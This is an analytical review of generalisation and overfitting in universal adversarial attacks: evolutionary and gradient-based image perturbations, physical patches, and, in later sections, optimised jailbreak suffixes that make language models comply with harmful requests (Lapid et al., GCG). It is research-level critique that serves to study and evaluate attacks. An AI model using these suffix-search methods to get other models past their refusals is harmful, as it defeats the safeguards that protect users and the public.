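Wang and colleagues changed the batch to keep the perturbation from specialising to 64 images. They first loaded a new batch in every generation, but found the signals too "chaotic" for steady progress, because a candidate could be the best on one batch and fail on the next. They settled on a new batch every four generations, which let the population partly adapt to each one.

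A single batch of 64 images is a weak guide to which candidate is better, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose one candidate is truly two points better than another, and the two have the same outcome on 87.5% of images. The difference between their scores on one batch then has a standard error of 4.4 points, and the better candidate ranks higher only about two times in three. With a new batch in each generation, the ranking errors change every time, and a population of 50 has little chance to average them out. The compromise of keeping each batch for four generations makes selection steadier but allows some overfitting to those 64 images.

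The run uses each batch for four generations, so it uses 16 batches in total, or 1,024 images if none repeats. One batch can cover at most 6.4% of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A random draw of 1,024 images would include about 640 classes, leaving more than a third unused in the search. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not sample all classes in each generation.

They suggest averaging the fitness over several batches in each generation. With four batches of 64, the standard error of a candidate's score falls from about 6 points to 3, and the better of the two candidates above ranks higher about four times in five. The number of image evaluations in the whole run rises fourfold, from about 205,000 to 819,000. They also propose a two-phase search, which would find a reasonably good perturbation on one batch and then refine it on several, but they tested neither idea.

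### The evidence for rotating batches

Wang and colleagues report that the misclassification score rose from 0.5156 in generation 1 to 0.5469 in generation 64, and call this an increase in effectiveness. On a batch of 64, these scores correspond to 33 and 35 misclassified images. The two generations used different batches, so the two extra images may well reflect an easier batch. If each score is treated as that of one fixed perturbation, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 14 percentage points to a rise of 20.

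The search mainly made the patterns much fainter. Their norm fell from about 110 to about 40, while the misclassification rate stayed roughly the same. The random patterns of the first generation already produced a misclassification rate of about 52%, although GoogLeNet misclassifies about 19 of 64 images with no attack. Wang and colleagues do not report the misclassification rate for random noise of the final size, which is needed to separate the effect of optimisation from that of noise in general.

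They also tested the final perturbation on three networks, although they had optimised it only against GoogLeNet.

| Network | Accuracy with no attack | Accuracy with the perturbation | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.8% | 40.6% | 29.2 points |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 30.9% | 45.2 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1% | 58.2% | 22.9 points |

Wang and colleagues do not say which images these accuracies come from. They describe ImageNet's training and validation sets, but not which one they used for the search or the final test. The figures cannot come from a single batch of 64, since no whole number of images out of 64 gives 69.8% or 30.9%. They could come from all 1,024 images used in the search, in which case the table would report success on the attack training set. If the final test used all 50,000 validation images, any overlap would hardly matter, because the 1,024 search images would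 make up 2% of the total and could shift the accuracy by at most about two points.

GoogLeNet's final misclassification rate was 59.4%, higher than the 54.7% on the last fitness batch. This does not look like overfitting, but one batch is too small to be sure. Even if the table used only new images, these two figures would be compatible with an average gap of about 7 points over repeated runs. The large drop on ResNet-50 suggests that the pattern does more than exploit GoogLeNet's particular errors on a few images. But if the test images were the search images, some of them may be images that any network would easily misclassify once perturbed.

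Wang and colleagues report no run with a fixed batch, so their results don't show how much changing the batch helped. They compare their result with that of an earlier genetic algorithm from *Deep Learning Security Breach by Evolutionary Universal Perturbation Attack (EUPA)* (Gupta, Khosravy and colleagues, 2024). That attack lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy from 69.8% to 44.6% in 1,408 rounds, with a mean squared change of 394 per colour value, or a typical change of about 20 on a scale from 0 to 255. Wang and colleagues lowered accuracy to 40.6% in 64 generations, with a mean squared change below 50, or a typical change of about 7. But besides changing the batch, they switched from whole numbers to decimals, changed the fitness function, removed elitism and varied the rates of crossover and mutation during the run, and any of these could account for the improvement.

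A direct test would run the same algorithm with a fixed batch, a new batch every generation and a new batch every four generations, then compare the results on the same unseen images. The existing run could also provide an estimate with less computation. Whenever the batch changes, the algorithm uses 64 new images to score candidates that it bred on the old ones. The drop in the population's average score then shows how much of the recent gain was specific to the old batch. Some batches are easier than others, but these differences largely cancel out over the run's 15 batch changes. Wang and colleagues plot the misclassification rate on the rotating batches but don't report the drops.

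### A fresh subset for every candidate

Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023), in *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, used a genetic algorithm to find a single suffix that would make a language model comply with many harmful requests. They used 70% of the requests for training and 30% for testing, repeated the split with a second random seed, and averaged the two results. They evolved populations of 10, 20 or 30 suffixes for 100 generations.

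Each time the algorithm scored a suffix, it drew a new random subset of 50 training requests. The fitness measured how closely the model's replies resembled a compliant answer, using numerical representations of the two texts. The algorithm kept the fittest fifth of the population in each generation, a practice called elitism. It apparently rescored these survivors, because the reported 50,000 queries for the smallest population equal 10 suffixes times 50 requests times 100 generations. Reusing the two survivors' old scores would have reduced the total to about 40,000.

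In this design, a suffix that scores well because it drew easy requests cannot pass that advantage to its offspring, which are scored on a different draw. However, comparisons between suffixes are noisier, because one may be scored on an easier subset than another. If each suffix is scored yes-or-no on 50 requests, success rates are near 50%, and two suffixes have the same outcome on 87.5% of requests, the standard error of the difference between them is 5 percentage points on a shared subset and 10 on separate ones. Wang and colleagues found the signal too noisy when they changed the batch every generation, yet Lapid and colleagues made progress with even more variation. Their fitness measure was graded instead of yes-or-no, which may have helped, and their task may have been easier.

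Lapid and colleagues report results for 27 combinations of population size, suffix length and text-comparison model on each of two small language models from 2023. Success rates on the test requests ranged from 90.7% to 98.4% for Vicuna-7b and from 95.5% to 99.7% for LLaMA2-7b-chat. Without a suffix, the rates were 0.6% and 16.3%, respectively. They counted a reply as a success if it opened with a set phrase of agreement and contained none of five refusal phrases, so these rates do not measure whether the content was harmful.

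Lapid and colleagues do not report success on the training requests, so the generalisation gap cannot be calculated. But training success cannot exceed 100%, so given the high test results, the gap was at most 9.3 percentage points for Vicuna and 4.5 for LLaMA 2. These limits apply only to new requests from the same collection.

The results for different suffix lengths weakly suggest overfitting, since a longer suffix has more freedom to fit the training requests. Averaged over the other settings, test success fell from 96.2% with suffixes of 20 tokens (the word pieces that a language model reads) to 94.4% with 60 tokens on Vicuna, and from 98.9% to 98.5% on LLaMA 2. Overfitting could produce this pattern, but it could also arise because longer strings are harder to search in the same number of generations. Training success would distinguish the two explanations, because it should rise with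 length under overfitting and fall if the search was less effective.

### An attack with both scores

Baia, Milani and Poggioni (2021), in *Combining Attack Success Rate and Detection Rate for effective Universal Adversarial Attacks*, report both figures. They evolved a sequence of photo filters, like those in phone apps, that changes properties such as contrast and brightness and causes a network to mislabel CIFAR-10 images. An outer evolutionary algorithm chose the filters, and an inner one adjusted two strength settings for each. The search used a fixed set of 200 images, and the final test used 9,800 others. The network had not been trained on any of these images.

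| Filters in the sequence | Success on the 200 images used in the search | Success on 9,800 unseen images | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74.0% | 71.9% | 2.1 points |
| 6 | 80.5% | 78.6% | 1.9 points |
| 7 | 82.5% | 79.5% | 3.0 points |
| 8 | 83.5% | 79.2% | 4.3 points |

The gaps are small even though the images never changed. A sequence of eight filters has only 16 strength settings and eight choices of filter, compared with 150,528 adjustable values for a noise pattern, so it is much less able to fit individual images. The eighth filter raised success on the training images by one point and lowered it slightly on the unseen ones, as expected from mild overfitting. However, the standard error of a score on 200 images is about 3 points, and the four sequences probably shared the same sample, which may have been unusually easy or hard, so the trend could be chance.

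These scores are from the end of each run. None of the three attack papers plots success by generation on both training and unseen inputs. Such a plot would show when a gap between the two appears and whether changing the batch delays it.

### Random subsets in genetic programming

Researchers in genetic programming have studied changing samples more directly. They use evolutionary algorithms to produce small programs or formulas that make predictions from data. These programs can overfit their training cases, much as a perturbation can overfit the images used to make it.

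*Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) sets out the main options for subsampling, including one fixed subset for the whole run and a new subset of the same size in each generation. Wang and colleagues' four-generation batches fall between these two. The noise they encountered is also familiar in genetic programming. *Applying Dynamic Training-Subset Selection Methods Using Genetic Programming for Forecasting Implied Volatility* (2020) illustrates how, with random subsets, the error of the best program jumps from one generation to the next as the sample changes.

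Early results favoured changing the training sample often. In *Experiments on Controlling Overfitting in Genetic Programming*, Goncalves and Silva (2011) built a toy problem on which a perfect fit to the training data guarantees poor results on new data. Random sampling reduced overfitting significantly with settings that made the samples vary as much as possible between generations. In *Random Sampling Technique for Overfitting Control in Genetic Programming*, Goncalves, Silva and colleagues (2012) tried the method on three real datasets. It reduced overfitting on all three and improved performance on test data for two.

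Langdon and Harman (2013), in *Using Genetic Programming to Model Software*, also changed the sample every generation. In one task, they scored 10,000 programs on 431 of 2,357 DNA sequences at a time, and they say that such sampling had helped generalisation in earlier work. They grouped the examples by the value to be predicted, drew equally from each group where possible, and used every example in a group before reusing any. An image attack could group its images by class and sample them the same way, so that easily fooled classes would not be much more common in one batch than in the next.

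A larger comparison did not confirm the benefit. Žegklitz and Pošík (2015), in *Model Selection and Overfitting in Genetic Programming*, tested nine ways of handling the training data on six datasets, with 96 runs of each. Using the full training set in every generation was best, or statistically tied for best, on all six.

Their results also show why a small gap between training and test error can be misleading. On a breast-cancer dataset, programs evolved on the full training set had a median error of 6.5% on training data and 7.6% on test data. Programs evolved on one randomly chosen case per generation had errors of 31.8% and 31.0%, with no gap because they had learned little. On a forest-fire dataset, programs evolved on the full training set clearly overfitted, with a median error of zero on training data and 2.1 on test data. Programs evolved on one case per generation overfitted less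 but predicted new cases worse, with a median test error of 7.0.

An attacker faces the same trade-off. Changing the images more often may reduce the gap between training and test success but leave the perturbation weaker on new images, so a researcher has to report both the gap and the success on new images. Žegklitz and Pošík conclude that the benefit of random sampling depends on the data. It is uncertain how far these results apply to perturbations, because a program can change its structure and grow, while a noise pattern has a fixed number of values.

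### Attacks on single images

Evolutionary attacks on single images, such as the one Kim and colleagues published in 2026, do not have this overfitting problem when the attacker applies each perturbation only to its own image. If the network always gives the same answer to the same input, a candidate that fools it once will fool it again, so neither elitism nor picking the best of 50 candidates inflates the measured success rate.

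The distinction depends on the claim, not the algorithm. *A Black-box Adversarial Attack Strategy with Adjustable Sparsity and Generalizability* uses the same differential-evolution method, DEceit, to make perturbations meant to work on many images and perturbations for a single image.

If the target's answers vary from one query to the next, as when a language model samples its words at random or a classifier adds random noise to its inputs, a perturbation can succeed once by luck, even on the input it was made for. To find out how often it works, the researcher has to query the model again after the search has ended.

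## Gradient-based universal perturbations and patches

A gradient-based attack gets much more information than an evolutionary attack, which gets only one score for each candidate. Every image provides a gradient for each of the 150,528 colour values, so the attack can fit its training set more closely. With so many adjustable values, the general bounds put no useful limit on overfitting. Yet in the study that introduced universal perturbations, the largest measured gap between success on the attack training set and success on held-out images was 2.4 percentage points.

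### Building a perturbation image by image

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues start with a perturbation of zero and go through the training images one at a time. If the current perturbation $\delta$ already changes the network's label for an image, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it looks for the smallest extra change $r$ that would push the perturbed image across the boundary to another label:

$$r_i=\arg\min_r\|r\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat k(x_i+\delta+r)\neq\hat k(x_i),$$

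where $\hat k(x)$ is the label that the network gives to $x$. The algorithm adds $r_i$ to the perturbation and brings the total back within the size limit. This can undo some of what worked for earlier images, so it makes several passes over the whole set. After each pass it computes the fooling rate on the training images, and it stops once that rate exceeds a chosen target.

The training rate is a proxy for the rate on all natural images, which nobody can compute. One weakness of this rule is that the search continues while the training rate is below the target, even if success on new images has stopped rising.

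Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report fooling rates on both the 10,000 images used in the search and the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. The table gives the results for six networks when each colour value could change by at most 10. The last column gives the gap between the two rates when the limit was on the perturbation's Euclidean length instead.

| Network | Training images | Unseen images | Gap | Gap with the length limit |
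|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.1% | 93.3% | −0.2 points | −0.2 points |
| VGG-F | 93.8% | 93.7% | 0.1 points | −1.1 points |
| VGG-16 | 78.5% | 78.3% | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% | 0.0 points | 2.4 points |
| GoogLeNet | 80.8% | 78.9% | 1.9 points | 0.9 points |
| ResNet-152 | 85.4% | 84.0% | 1.4 points | 1.2 points |

The average gap is 0.6 points under either limit. Each gap has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so several of them could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for VGG-F's negative gap of 1.1 points, which is almost three standard errors below zero. Overfitting cannot explain it either, because overfitting makes the training score too high. The reason may be that the network is harder to fool on the images it was trained on, which would make the other gaps in the table somewhat too small as well.

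The attack became much weaker with fewer images. A perturbation made from 500 images fooled GoogLeNet on a little over 30% of the validation set, compared with 78.9% for one made from 10,000. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues considered even 30% remarkable, since 500 images is fewer than one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They do not report the fooling rate on those 500 images. A rate near 80% would mean a gap of about 50 points and bad overfitting, while a rate of 35% would mean that the search had stalled and the attack was poor even on the images used to make it, with hardly any gap.

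### Adding up gradients before taking a step

Later attacks update the perturbation on a batch of images at a time. The ordinary method, stochastic projected gradient descent, averages the gradient $g$ of the loss over the batch and takes a signed step:

$$\delta\leftarrow\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g).$$

Taking the sign of the gradient keeps its direction for each colour value and discards its size, so a colour value with a gradient of 0.70 moves by the same amount, $\alpha$, as one with a gradient of 0.01.

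According to *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, this loses too much information when the batches are small. Different photographs call for different changes, so the gradients of successive small batches often disagree. The paper gives a toy example with two successive gradients for four colour values:

$$g_1=(-0.01,\ 0.10,\ 0.05,\ 0.70),\qquad g_2=(1.00,\ 0.02,\ 0.30,\ -0.01).$$

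The two batch gradients have signs $(-1,1,1,1)$ and $(1,1,1,-1)$, so the two steps together change the perturbation by $(0,2,2,0)$ times $\alpha$. The first and last values have by far the strongest gradients, but they end up where they started because a gradient of only −0.01 in the other batch cancels each one's step. Adding the gradients before taking the sign gives $(0.99,\ 0.12,\ 0.35,\ 0.69)$, so all four values move up.

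Larger batches also reduce the problem, since an average over more images is steadier. But research on training neural networks suggests that large batches tend to find sharp optima, where a small shift makes the result much worse. A perturbation at a sharp optimum would do well on its own training images and much worse on slightly different ones. In the paper's experiments, the average fooling rate rose with batch size, then fell at very large batch sizes.

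Stochastic gradient aggregation is an attempt to keep the noise of small batches without the cancelled steps. For VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, it works as follows:

1. Take a large batch of 250 images and make a temporary copy of the perturbation.
2. Draw 10 images from the large batch and compute the gradient at the temporary copy.
3. Move the temporary copy by one signed step, and add the full gradient, with its strength intact, to a running total.
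4. Repeat the previous two steps 100 times, which uses each image about four times.
5. Discard the temporary copy and move the real perturbation by one signed step in the direction of the total.

If the temporary copy stayed still, the total would be almost proportional to the large-batch gradient. The method therefore differs from large-batch optimisation mainly because the copy moves, so the total combines gradients from many nearby perturbations. A genetic algorithm that changes its batch also uses varied images, but it acts on each batch's scores before evaluating the next one.

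The experiments follow the now-standard ImageNet design of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, with perturbations made from 10 random training images per class and capped at 10/255. Gradient aggregation reached an average fooling rate of 95.93% across five networks, each attacked with a perturbation made for it, compared with 94.88% for AT-UAP, the best earlier method.

The 95.93% came from a version with momentum, a common technique that carries part of the earlier gradients into each new one. The paper's detailed results allow a fairer comparison. Without momentum, the average was 92.8% for ordinary batches and 95.3% for gradient aggregation. With momentum, ordinary batches reached 95.2%, slightly above AT-UAP, and aggregation added only 0.8 points.

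It is also unclear whether the method reduces overfitting. The paper reports success only on unseen images, and in its toy example the search moves in a poor direction, which would lower success on the training images too. Aggregation may have raised success on both sets without changing the gap between them.

The differences were larger with 500 training images. Gradient aggregation had an average fooling rate of 78.6% on the validation set, against 63.0% for ordinary batches and 28.7% for the original image-by-image algorithm. The drop in fooling rate from using fewer images varied greatly between networks. The rate was 3 points lower on AlexNet than for the version without momentum on 10,000 images, and 41 points lower on ResNet-152, where it fell from 93.2% to 52.1%.

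Overfitting is the most obvious explanation for such a fall, but the number of search steps may also matter. In the main experiments, the search made 20 passes over the images in batches of 250, which is 800 steps for 10,000 images. If those settings stayed the same, the search took only 40 steps with 500 images. Measuring success on those 500 images would show whether the perturbation had overfitted them or had not finished fitting them.

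### Varying the network and the images together

Zhang and colleagues try to prevent overfitting by making the training conditions harder. In ordinary optimisation, the network's weights and the images stay fixed, so a perturbation can rely on accidental features of either. Their maximin method first changes both in the defender's favour, and then asks the perturbation to succeed anyway:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal L\big(f_{\theta_i^*}(x_i^*+\delta),y_i\big),\qquad(\theta_i^*,x_i^*)=\arg\min_{\substack{\|\theta'-\theta\|_2\le\rho\\ \|x'-x_i\|_2\le r}}\mathcal L\big(f_{\theta'}(x'),y_i\big).$$

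$\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and $y_i$ is the label that the unaltered network gives to the clean image. The inner problem is to find weights $\theta_i^*$ and an image $x_i^*$, both close to the originals, that make the network as confident as possible in that label. The limits $\rho$ and $r$ set how far each may move.

Solving this separately for every image would mean storing thousands of altered networks, so Zhang and colleagues use one altered network per batch. They take 10 steps to adjust the weights on the clean images, then 10 steps to adjust the images for the altered network. They update the perturbation using the altered network and images, discard both, and start the next batch from the original network. The limits on these changes start small and grow with each pass, because starting with large changes made the attack less effective.

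Compared with adjusting neither the network nor the images, adjusting the network first was consistently better, while alternating between them one step at a time was consistently worse. Zhang and colleagues explain that a network should adapt only to natural images, since adapting it to altered ones could make it model the real data less well.

With 10,000 images the benefit was small. The average fooling rate on the network used in the search was 95.92%, compared with 94.98% when Zhang and colleagues ran gradient aggregation themselves. They also tested each perturbation on all five networks. Across these 25 combinations, 20 of which tested transfer, the average fooling rate was 2.8 percentage points higher than for gradient aggregation.

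With 500 images, that advantage grew to 12.1 points. On the network used in the search, the maximin method averaged 92.3% and gradient aggregation 77.9%. The maximin method thus lost less than 4 points when the number of images fell from 10,000 to 500. On ResNet-152, the maximin method reached 83.9% in this comparison and gradient aggregation 43.0%.

A sharp fall at 500 images is therefore avoidable, but the reason for the improvement is less certain. AT-UAP, which alters the images but not the network, reached 80.5% on ResNet-152 from 500 images, close to the full maximin method. Both methods use Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each colour value, whereas gradient aggregation takes signed steps of fixed size. Some of the gain may come from Adam. Zhang and colleagues found that altering both the network and the images worked better than altering either alone, but they again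 report success only on unseen images.

The method also needs more computation. One perturbation for VGG-16 took 2 hours and 21 minutes, compared with 1 hour and 29 minutes for gradient aggregation and 28 minutes for ordinary batches.

### Success from a few images, or from none

Other researchers have made strong perturbations from far fewer than 500 images. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, do not optimise the fooling rate or the classification loss at all. They choose one of the network's internal layers and look for the perturbation that disturbs its output most, added up over $b$ images:

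$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty=10}\ \sum_{j=1}^{b}\|J(x_j)\,\delta\|_q^q.$$

$J(x)$ is the Jacobian matrix, which gives the layer's approximate response to any small change in the image $x$. The exponent $q$ sets how much weight the largest responses get. For 64 images and one layer of VGG-19, the full matrix would take up about 30 terabytes, so the algorithm computes only its products with particular vectors.

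These perturbations, made using 64 images and the most effective layer reported for each network, fooled VGG-16 on 52% of the 50,000 validation images, VGG-19 on 60% and ResNet-50 on 44%. A better choice of $q$ raised the VGG-19 rate to about 63%. Sixteen images were enough to reach 56%, and changing the images during the search made almost no difference. When Khrulkov and Oseledets ran the original image-by-image algorithm on 128 images, it fooled VGG-19 on only about 20%.

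They compared layers on the same 50,000 images they used to report success, so the best results include some selection bias. The bias is small because there are so many images. Even choosing among 50 equally good layers with independent errors would inflate the highest measured success rate by only about half a percentage point.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues, in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, obtained much higher rates from equally few images. They attribute the weak results of earlier small-sample attacks to overfitting, and counter it with data augmentation, randomly rotating, cropping and flipping the images during the search, often until the main object is no longer recognisable. Their loss pushes the network's output for the perturbed image away from its output for the clean one, so it needs no correct labels. Perturbations made from 64 images fooled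 VGG-16 on 96.0% of the validation images, VGG-19 on 94.9% and ResNet-50 on 91.8%. With 32 images, the rates were 93.5%, 93.5% and 91.8%.

These results show that 64 images can be enough. They are weaker evidence that overfitting was the problem, because the attack differs from the earlier ones in its loss and optimisation as well as its augmentation. Running the attack on the same 64 images without augmentation, and reporting its success on those images, would test this directly.

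*Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* varied the number of images used to make each perturbation while keeping the attack the same. On ResNet-50, perturbations made from 100 images succeeded about as often as those made from the largest training set, whether the target was any wrong label or "grey owl". The paper concludes that universal perturbations depend on the network and are "agnostic to the input data".

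That conclusion goes too far, because the experiment covers one network and the results for ResNet-152 show that some combinations of network and attack do need more images. The paper also reports ImageNet tests of perturbations made from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. With the best loss for directly optimised noise, the average fooling rate fell only from 96.1% with ImageNet images to 95.6% with COCO images. With a loss based on the margin between the two top labels, it fell from 88.3% to 77.5%.

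Some attacks make perturbations without using photographs. Zhang, Benz and colleagues instead used artificial images that resemble jigsaws of coloured pieces, and the resulting perturbations fooled five networks on an average of 84% of validation images. The original algorithm, which used real images, reached 82%. Replacing the jigsaws with Gaussian noise gave 68% and plain flat images gave 62%, so the training inputs still mattered.

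In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, Lee, Song and Son (2025) use the unfinished perturbation as a source of images. They noticed that a network may assign different labels to different parts of one perturbation. In one example, it labelled the whole pattern "safe" and smaller regions "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". At each step, the search adds random noise to the perturbation, cuts out 10 regions, enlarges them, and rotates, rescales or shuffles them. It then updates the perturbation to strongly activate the network's layers on these samples, giving more weight to the samples that the perturbation has affected least.

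The data-free perturbations had an average fooling rate of 89.95% on the network used in the search, about 6 points below gradient aggregation with real images. Across all 25 combinations of five networks, however, the data-free perturbations averaged 74.3% and those from gradient aggregation averaged 70.3%. Using real images thus helped the perturbations fit one network more than it helped them fool others.

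Lee, Song and Son's method has limits outside the networks they designed it for. On DeiT3, a transformer, the perturbation fooled only 9.5% of images, even though the search had used that network. Also, only the optimisation is "data-free". Lee, Song and Son explain in their supplement that they chose several settings by testing them on 1,000 images from ImageNet's training set, which served as an attack validation set.

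Of the studies that optimised on real photographs, only the one by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reports the success rate on training images, and only for 10,000 of them. For the others, the gap between the success rates on training and unseen images is at most 100% minus the rate on unseen images.

| Attack | Real images in the search | Attacked network | Success on unseen images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
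| Image by image | 10,000 | GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 1.9 points |
| Image by image | 500 | GoogLeNet | over 30% | under 70 points |
| Gradient aggregation with momentum | 10,000 | Average of five | 95.9% | at most 4.1 points |
| Gradient aggregation | 500 | Average of five | 78.6% | at most 21.4 points |
| Maximin | 10,000 | Average of five | 95.9% | at most 4.1 points |
| Maximin | 500 | Average of five | 92.3% | at most 7.7 points |
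| Layer disturbance | 64 | VGG-19 | 60% | at most 40 points |
| Augmented images | 64 | VGG-16 | 96.0% | at most 4.0 points |

The best attacks can therefore have only a small gap, even with 64 training images. The weaker ones could have a large gap or none. A single run with so few training images would also give a poor estimate of the gap.

### Why a pattern works on images it has not met

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute universal perturbations to the geometry of the network's decision boundaries, the surfaces in image space where the predicted label changes. If the boundaries near different images have similar orientations, a perturbation that moves one image across a boundary will move many others across too. A small sample of images is then enough to find such a perturbation.

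The results of Khrulkov and Oseledets fit this explanation. They search for a direction to which one layer is sensitive on many images at once, and the directions they find from 16 images are nearly as good as those from 64. Many of the patterns resemble edges, which the early layers of image classifiers detect in every photograph. The sensitivity also extends to other networks. For example, the best pattern made for VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images, compared with 52% for the pattern made for VGG-16 itself.

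There is more than one such direction. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the order of the training images, they got five different perturbations for GoogLeNet, and every pair was nearly perpendicular. The perturbations that work may still lie in a small part of the 150,528-dimensional space, with far fewer effective degrees of freedom. A bound that counts every possible pattern does not reflect this possibility.

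Another explanation is based on the observation that untargeted attacks tend to push most images towards one or a few dominant labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that these labels occupy large regions of image space, which would make them easy to reach from most images.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, where a perturbation with a fooling rate of 97.4% led the network to label 90.1% of all validation images "brain coral". If that label filled most of image space, random noise should often lead to it too. They added random noise that changed the label of 42.7% of images, but only 0.1% became "brain coral". This counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which the size of a label's region alone determines how often the network gives that label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had not committed to that version.

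Zhang, Benz and colleagues gave a network the perturbation alone, with no photograph underneath. The network's ranking of the classes almost matched its average ranking for perturbed photographs. In the deeper layers, its response to a perturbed photograph was also much closer to its response to the perturbation than to its response to the clean photograph. In effect, the perturbation determines the label and the photograph contributes little, which would explain why success carries over so well to new photographs.

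The training images influence which label becomes dominant. When Zhang, Benz and colleagues used images from a single class, they usually got the same dominant label in repeated runs, and a different one when they switched to another class. The overall fooling rate was only marginally lower than with images from all classes, so a perturbation can clearly depend on its training images and still work on most other images.

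Different perturbations largely fail on the same images. In one comparison of two perturbations for VGG-16, 1,282 of the 50,000 validation images resisted the first, 1,307 resisted the second, and 1,028 resisted both. If the failures were independent, about 34 images would have resisted both. The correlation between outcomes is about 0.79, which makes the selection bias from keeping the higher-scoring perturbation less than half what it would be if outcomes were independent. Many of the resistant images had repetitive patterns and strong edges.

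### Fitting the viewing conditions

A perturbation can also overfit to the input size used to make it. Zhang, Benz and colleagues made one for VGG-16 at 224 by 224 pixels, and it fooled the network on 89.5% of validation images at that size. At other sizes between 112 and 336 pixels, the rate was between 54% and 65%. The photographs were the same at every size, so more varied training images would not have revealed the problem.

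They then randomly resized the perturbation during the search. Success fell slightly at the original 224 pixels, to 86.2%, but rose from 54.1% to 64.3% at 168 pixels and from 62.9% to 71.5% at 336 pixels.

A patch replaces the pixels in one region instead of adding faint noise to the whole image. Once printed and placed on a real object, it normally appears at different positions, angles and distances, under different light and next to different things. If every training image shows it upright beside the same shelf, the optimisation can make the patch depend on that shelf, and the patch may fail when someone turns it or carries it into another room.

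The usual remedy is to average over random transformations, often called expectation over transformation. Let $A(x,\delta,t)$ be the image $x$ after the attacker has pasted in the patch $\delta$ with transformation $t$, which can include a position, a rotation, a size and a brightness. The objective becomes

$$\max_\delta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb E_{t\sim T}\Big[\mathcal L\big(f(A(x_i,\delta,t)),y_i\big)\Big].$$

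At each step, the search samples new transformations, pastes the patch using them, and computes the gradient through the whole operation. A pattern that works at only one angle scores poorly on average, so the search favors patterns that work over the whole range.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out*, use this idea against systems that recognise groceries from photographs. Shops scan goods from several sides and in varying light, which can weaken a patch made for one view. They argue that earlier patches depended too much on particular inputs and failed on product classes that were not used to make them. Their search for a patch starts from textures taken from 200 images that are hard for the network to classify. It then uses 15 artificial images for each of 200 products, each generated to be a typical example of its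 product according to the network. The patch covers about 0.4% of the picture.

An attacker who averages over transformations still needs varied images. A thousand rotations of one photograph all show the same scene, so a search on 32 photographs uses only 32 scenes, however often it transforms them. The attacker also has to choose the range $T$ in advance, and a patch can overfit to that range. If the training rotations stop at 20 degrees, a test within 20 degrees doesn't measure how well the patch works at 45 degrees.

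### Testing a patch on new scenes

The test also needs enough independent scenes. Suppose researchers optimise a patch on 32 photographs and test it on three others. If it succeeds on all three, its true success rate on new photographs could be as low as 37% at the usual 95% confidence level. If it succeeds on two, the rate could be as low as 14%. So even if a patch succeeds on every training and test photograph, its true success rate on new photographs could be more than 60 points below its training success rate.

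Testing each of the three photographs under 100 transformations gives 300 scores, but far less information than 300 separate photographs would. If any two scores from the same photograph have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 scores provide about as much information as six independent ones. If the three photographs show the same room, they provide even less evidence about other rooms.

Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, use a much better split. Their patches hide objects from a YOLOv5-family detector, and their objective averages over positions and random transformations. They optimized the patches on 23,453 COCO training images, checked progress on COCO's validation images, and reported success on its test images. All three sets contain everyday scenes from the same collection, so the test measures success on new scenes but not on images from a different source.

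They compare an ordinary patch, optimised on all 23,453 images, with a series of 25 patches made incrementally. For each patch in the series, the algorithm draws a random subset of the images, optimises for 200 passes over it, and then continues from the result on a new subset. The ordinary patch took 49 hours and scored 0.669 on the test images. The 25 incremental patches took 113 hours in total and scored 0.600 on average.

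These scores need a baseline, because a detector misses some objects even without a patch. The formula divides the detector's true-positive rate by the number of objects and subtracts the result from 1. Dividing a rate by a count makes little sense, so the score is presumably the share of labelled objects that the detector misses. Without a patch, the detector found 59.6% of objects in the general performance test, which would give a score of about 0.40. If that test is comparable to the patch test, and the patches don't help the detector find any additional objects, the ordinary patch hid about 44% of the objects that the detector would otherwise have found, and the incremental patches hid about 33%.

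Lee, Na and colleagues describe the performance of the two methods as comparable, but the incremental patches scored 7 points lower on average. Optimising for 200 passes on a small subset may have overfitted the patches to that subset and reduced their success on the test images. Each incremental patch also had only about 4.5 hours of computing time, less than a tenth of that used for each of the other patches, so it may have needed more optimisation. Comparing each patch's score on its latest subset with its score on the test images would help to distinguish the two explanations.

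## Reusable prompts and images against language models

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but a model may still comply if an attacker appends the right text. An automated search can build this text, which is then called an optimised suffix. It is usually short, often 20 tokens, and unreadable. The search starts from a meaningless string, tries replacement tokens, and keeps those that lower a loss. In GCG, a widely used method from 2023, the loss measures how unlikely the model is to open its reply with a set phrase of agreement. To make a reusable suffix, the search sums this loss over several training requests, much as an image attack averages over photographs.

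A 20-token suffix has far fewer possible forms than a noise pattern, but attackers often train it on only a few dozen requests. With 25 training requests and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the bound that counts every possible suffix allows the success rate on training requests to exceed the rate on new ones by 209 percentage points, so it does not rule out complete overfitting. The search could find a string that works only because the 25 requests share a topic or wording. The suffixes that Lapid and colleagues evolved had gaps of at most 9.3 points, but they were trained on 70% of a whole collection of requests.

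### The next rows of the same file

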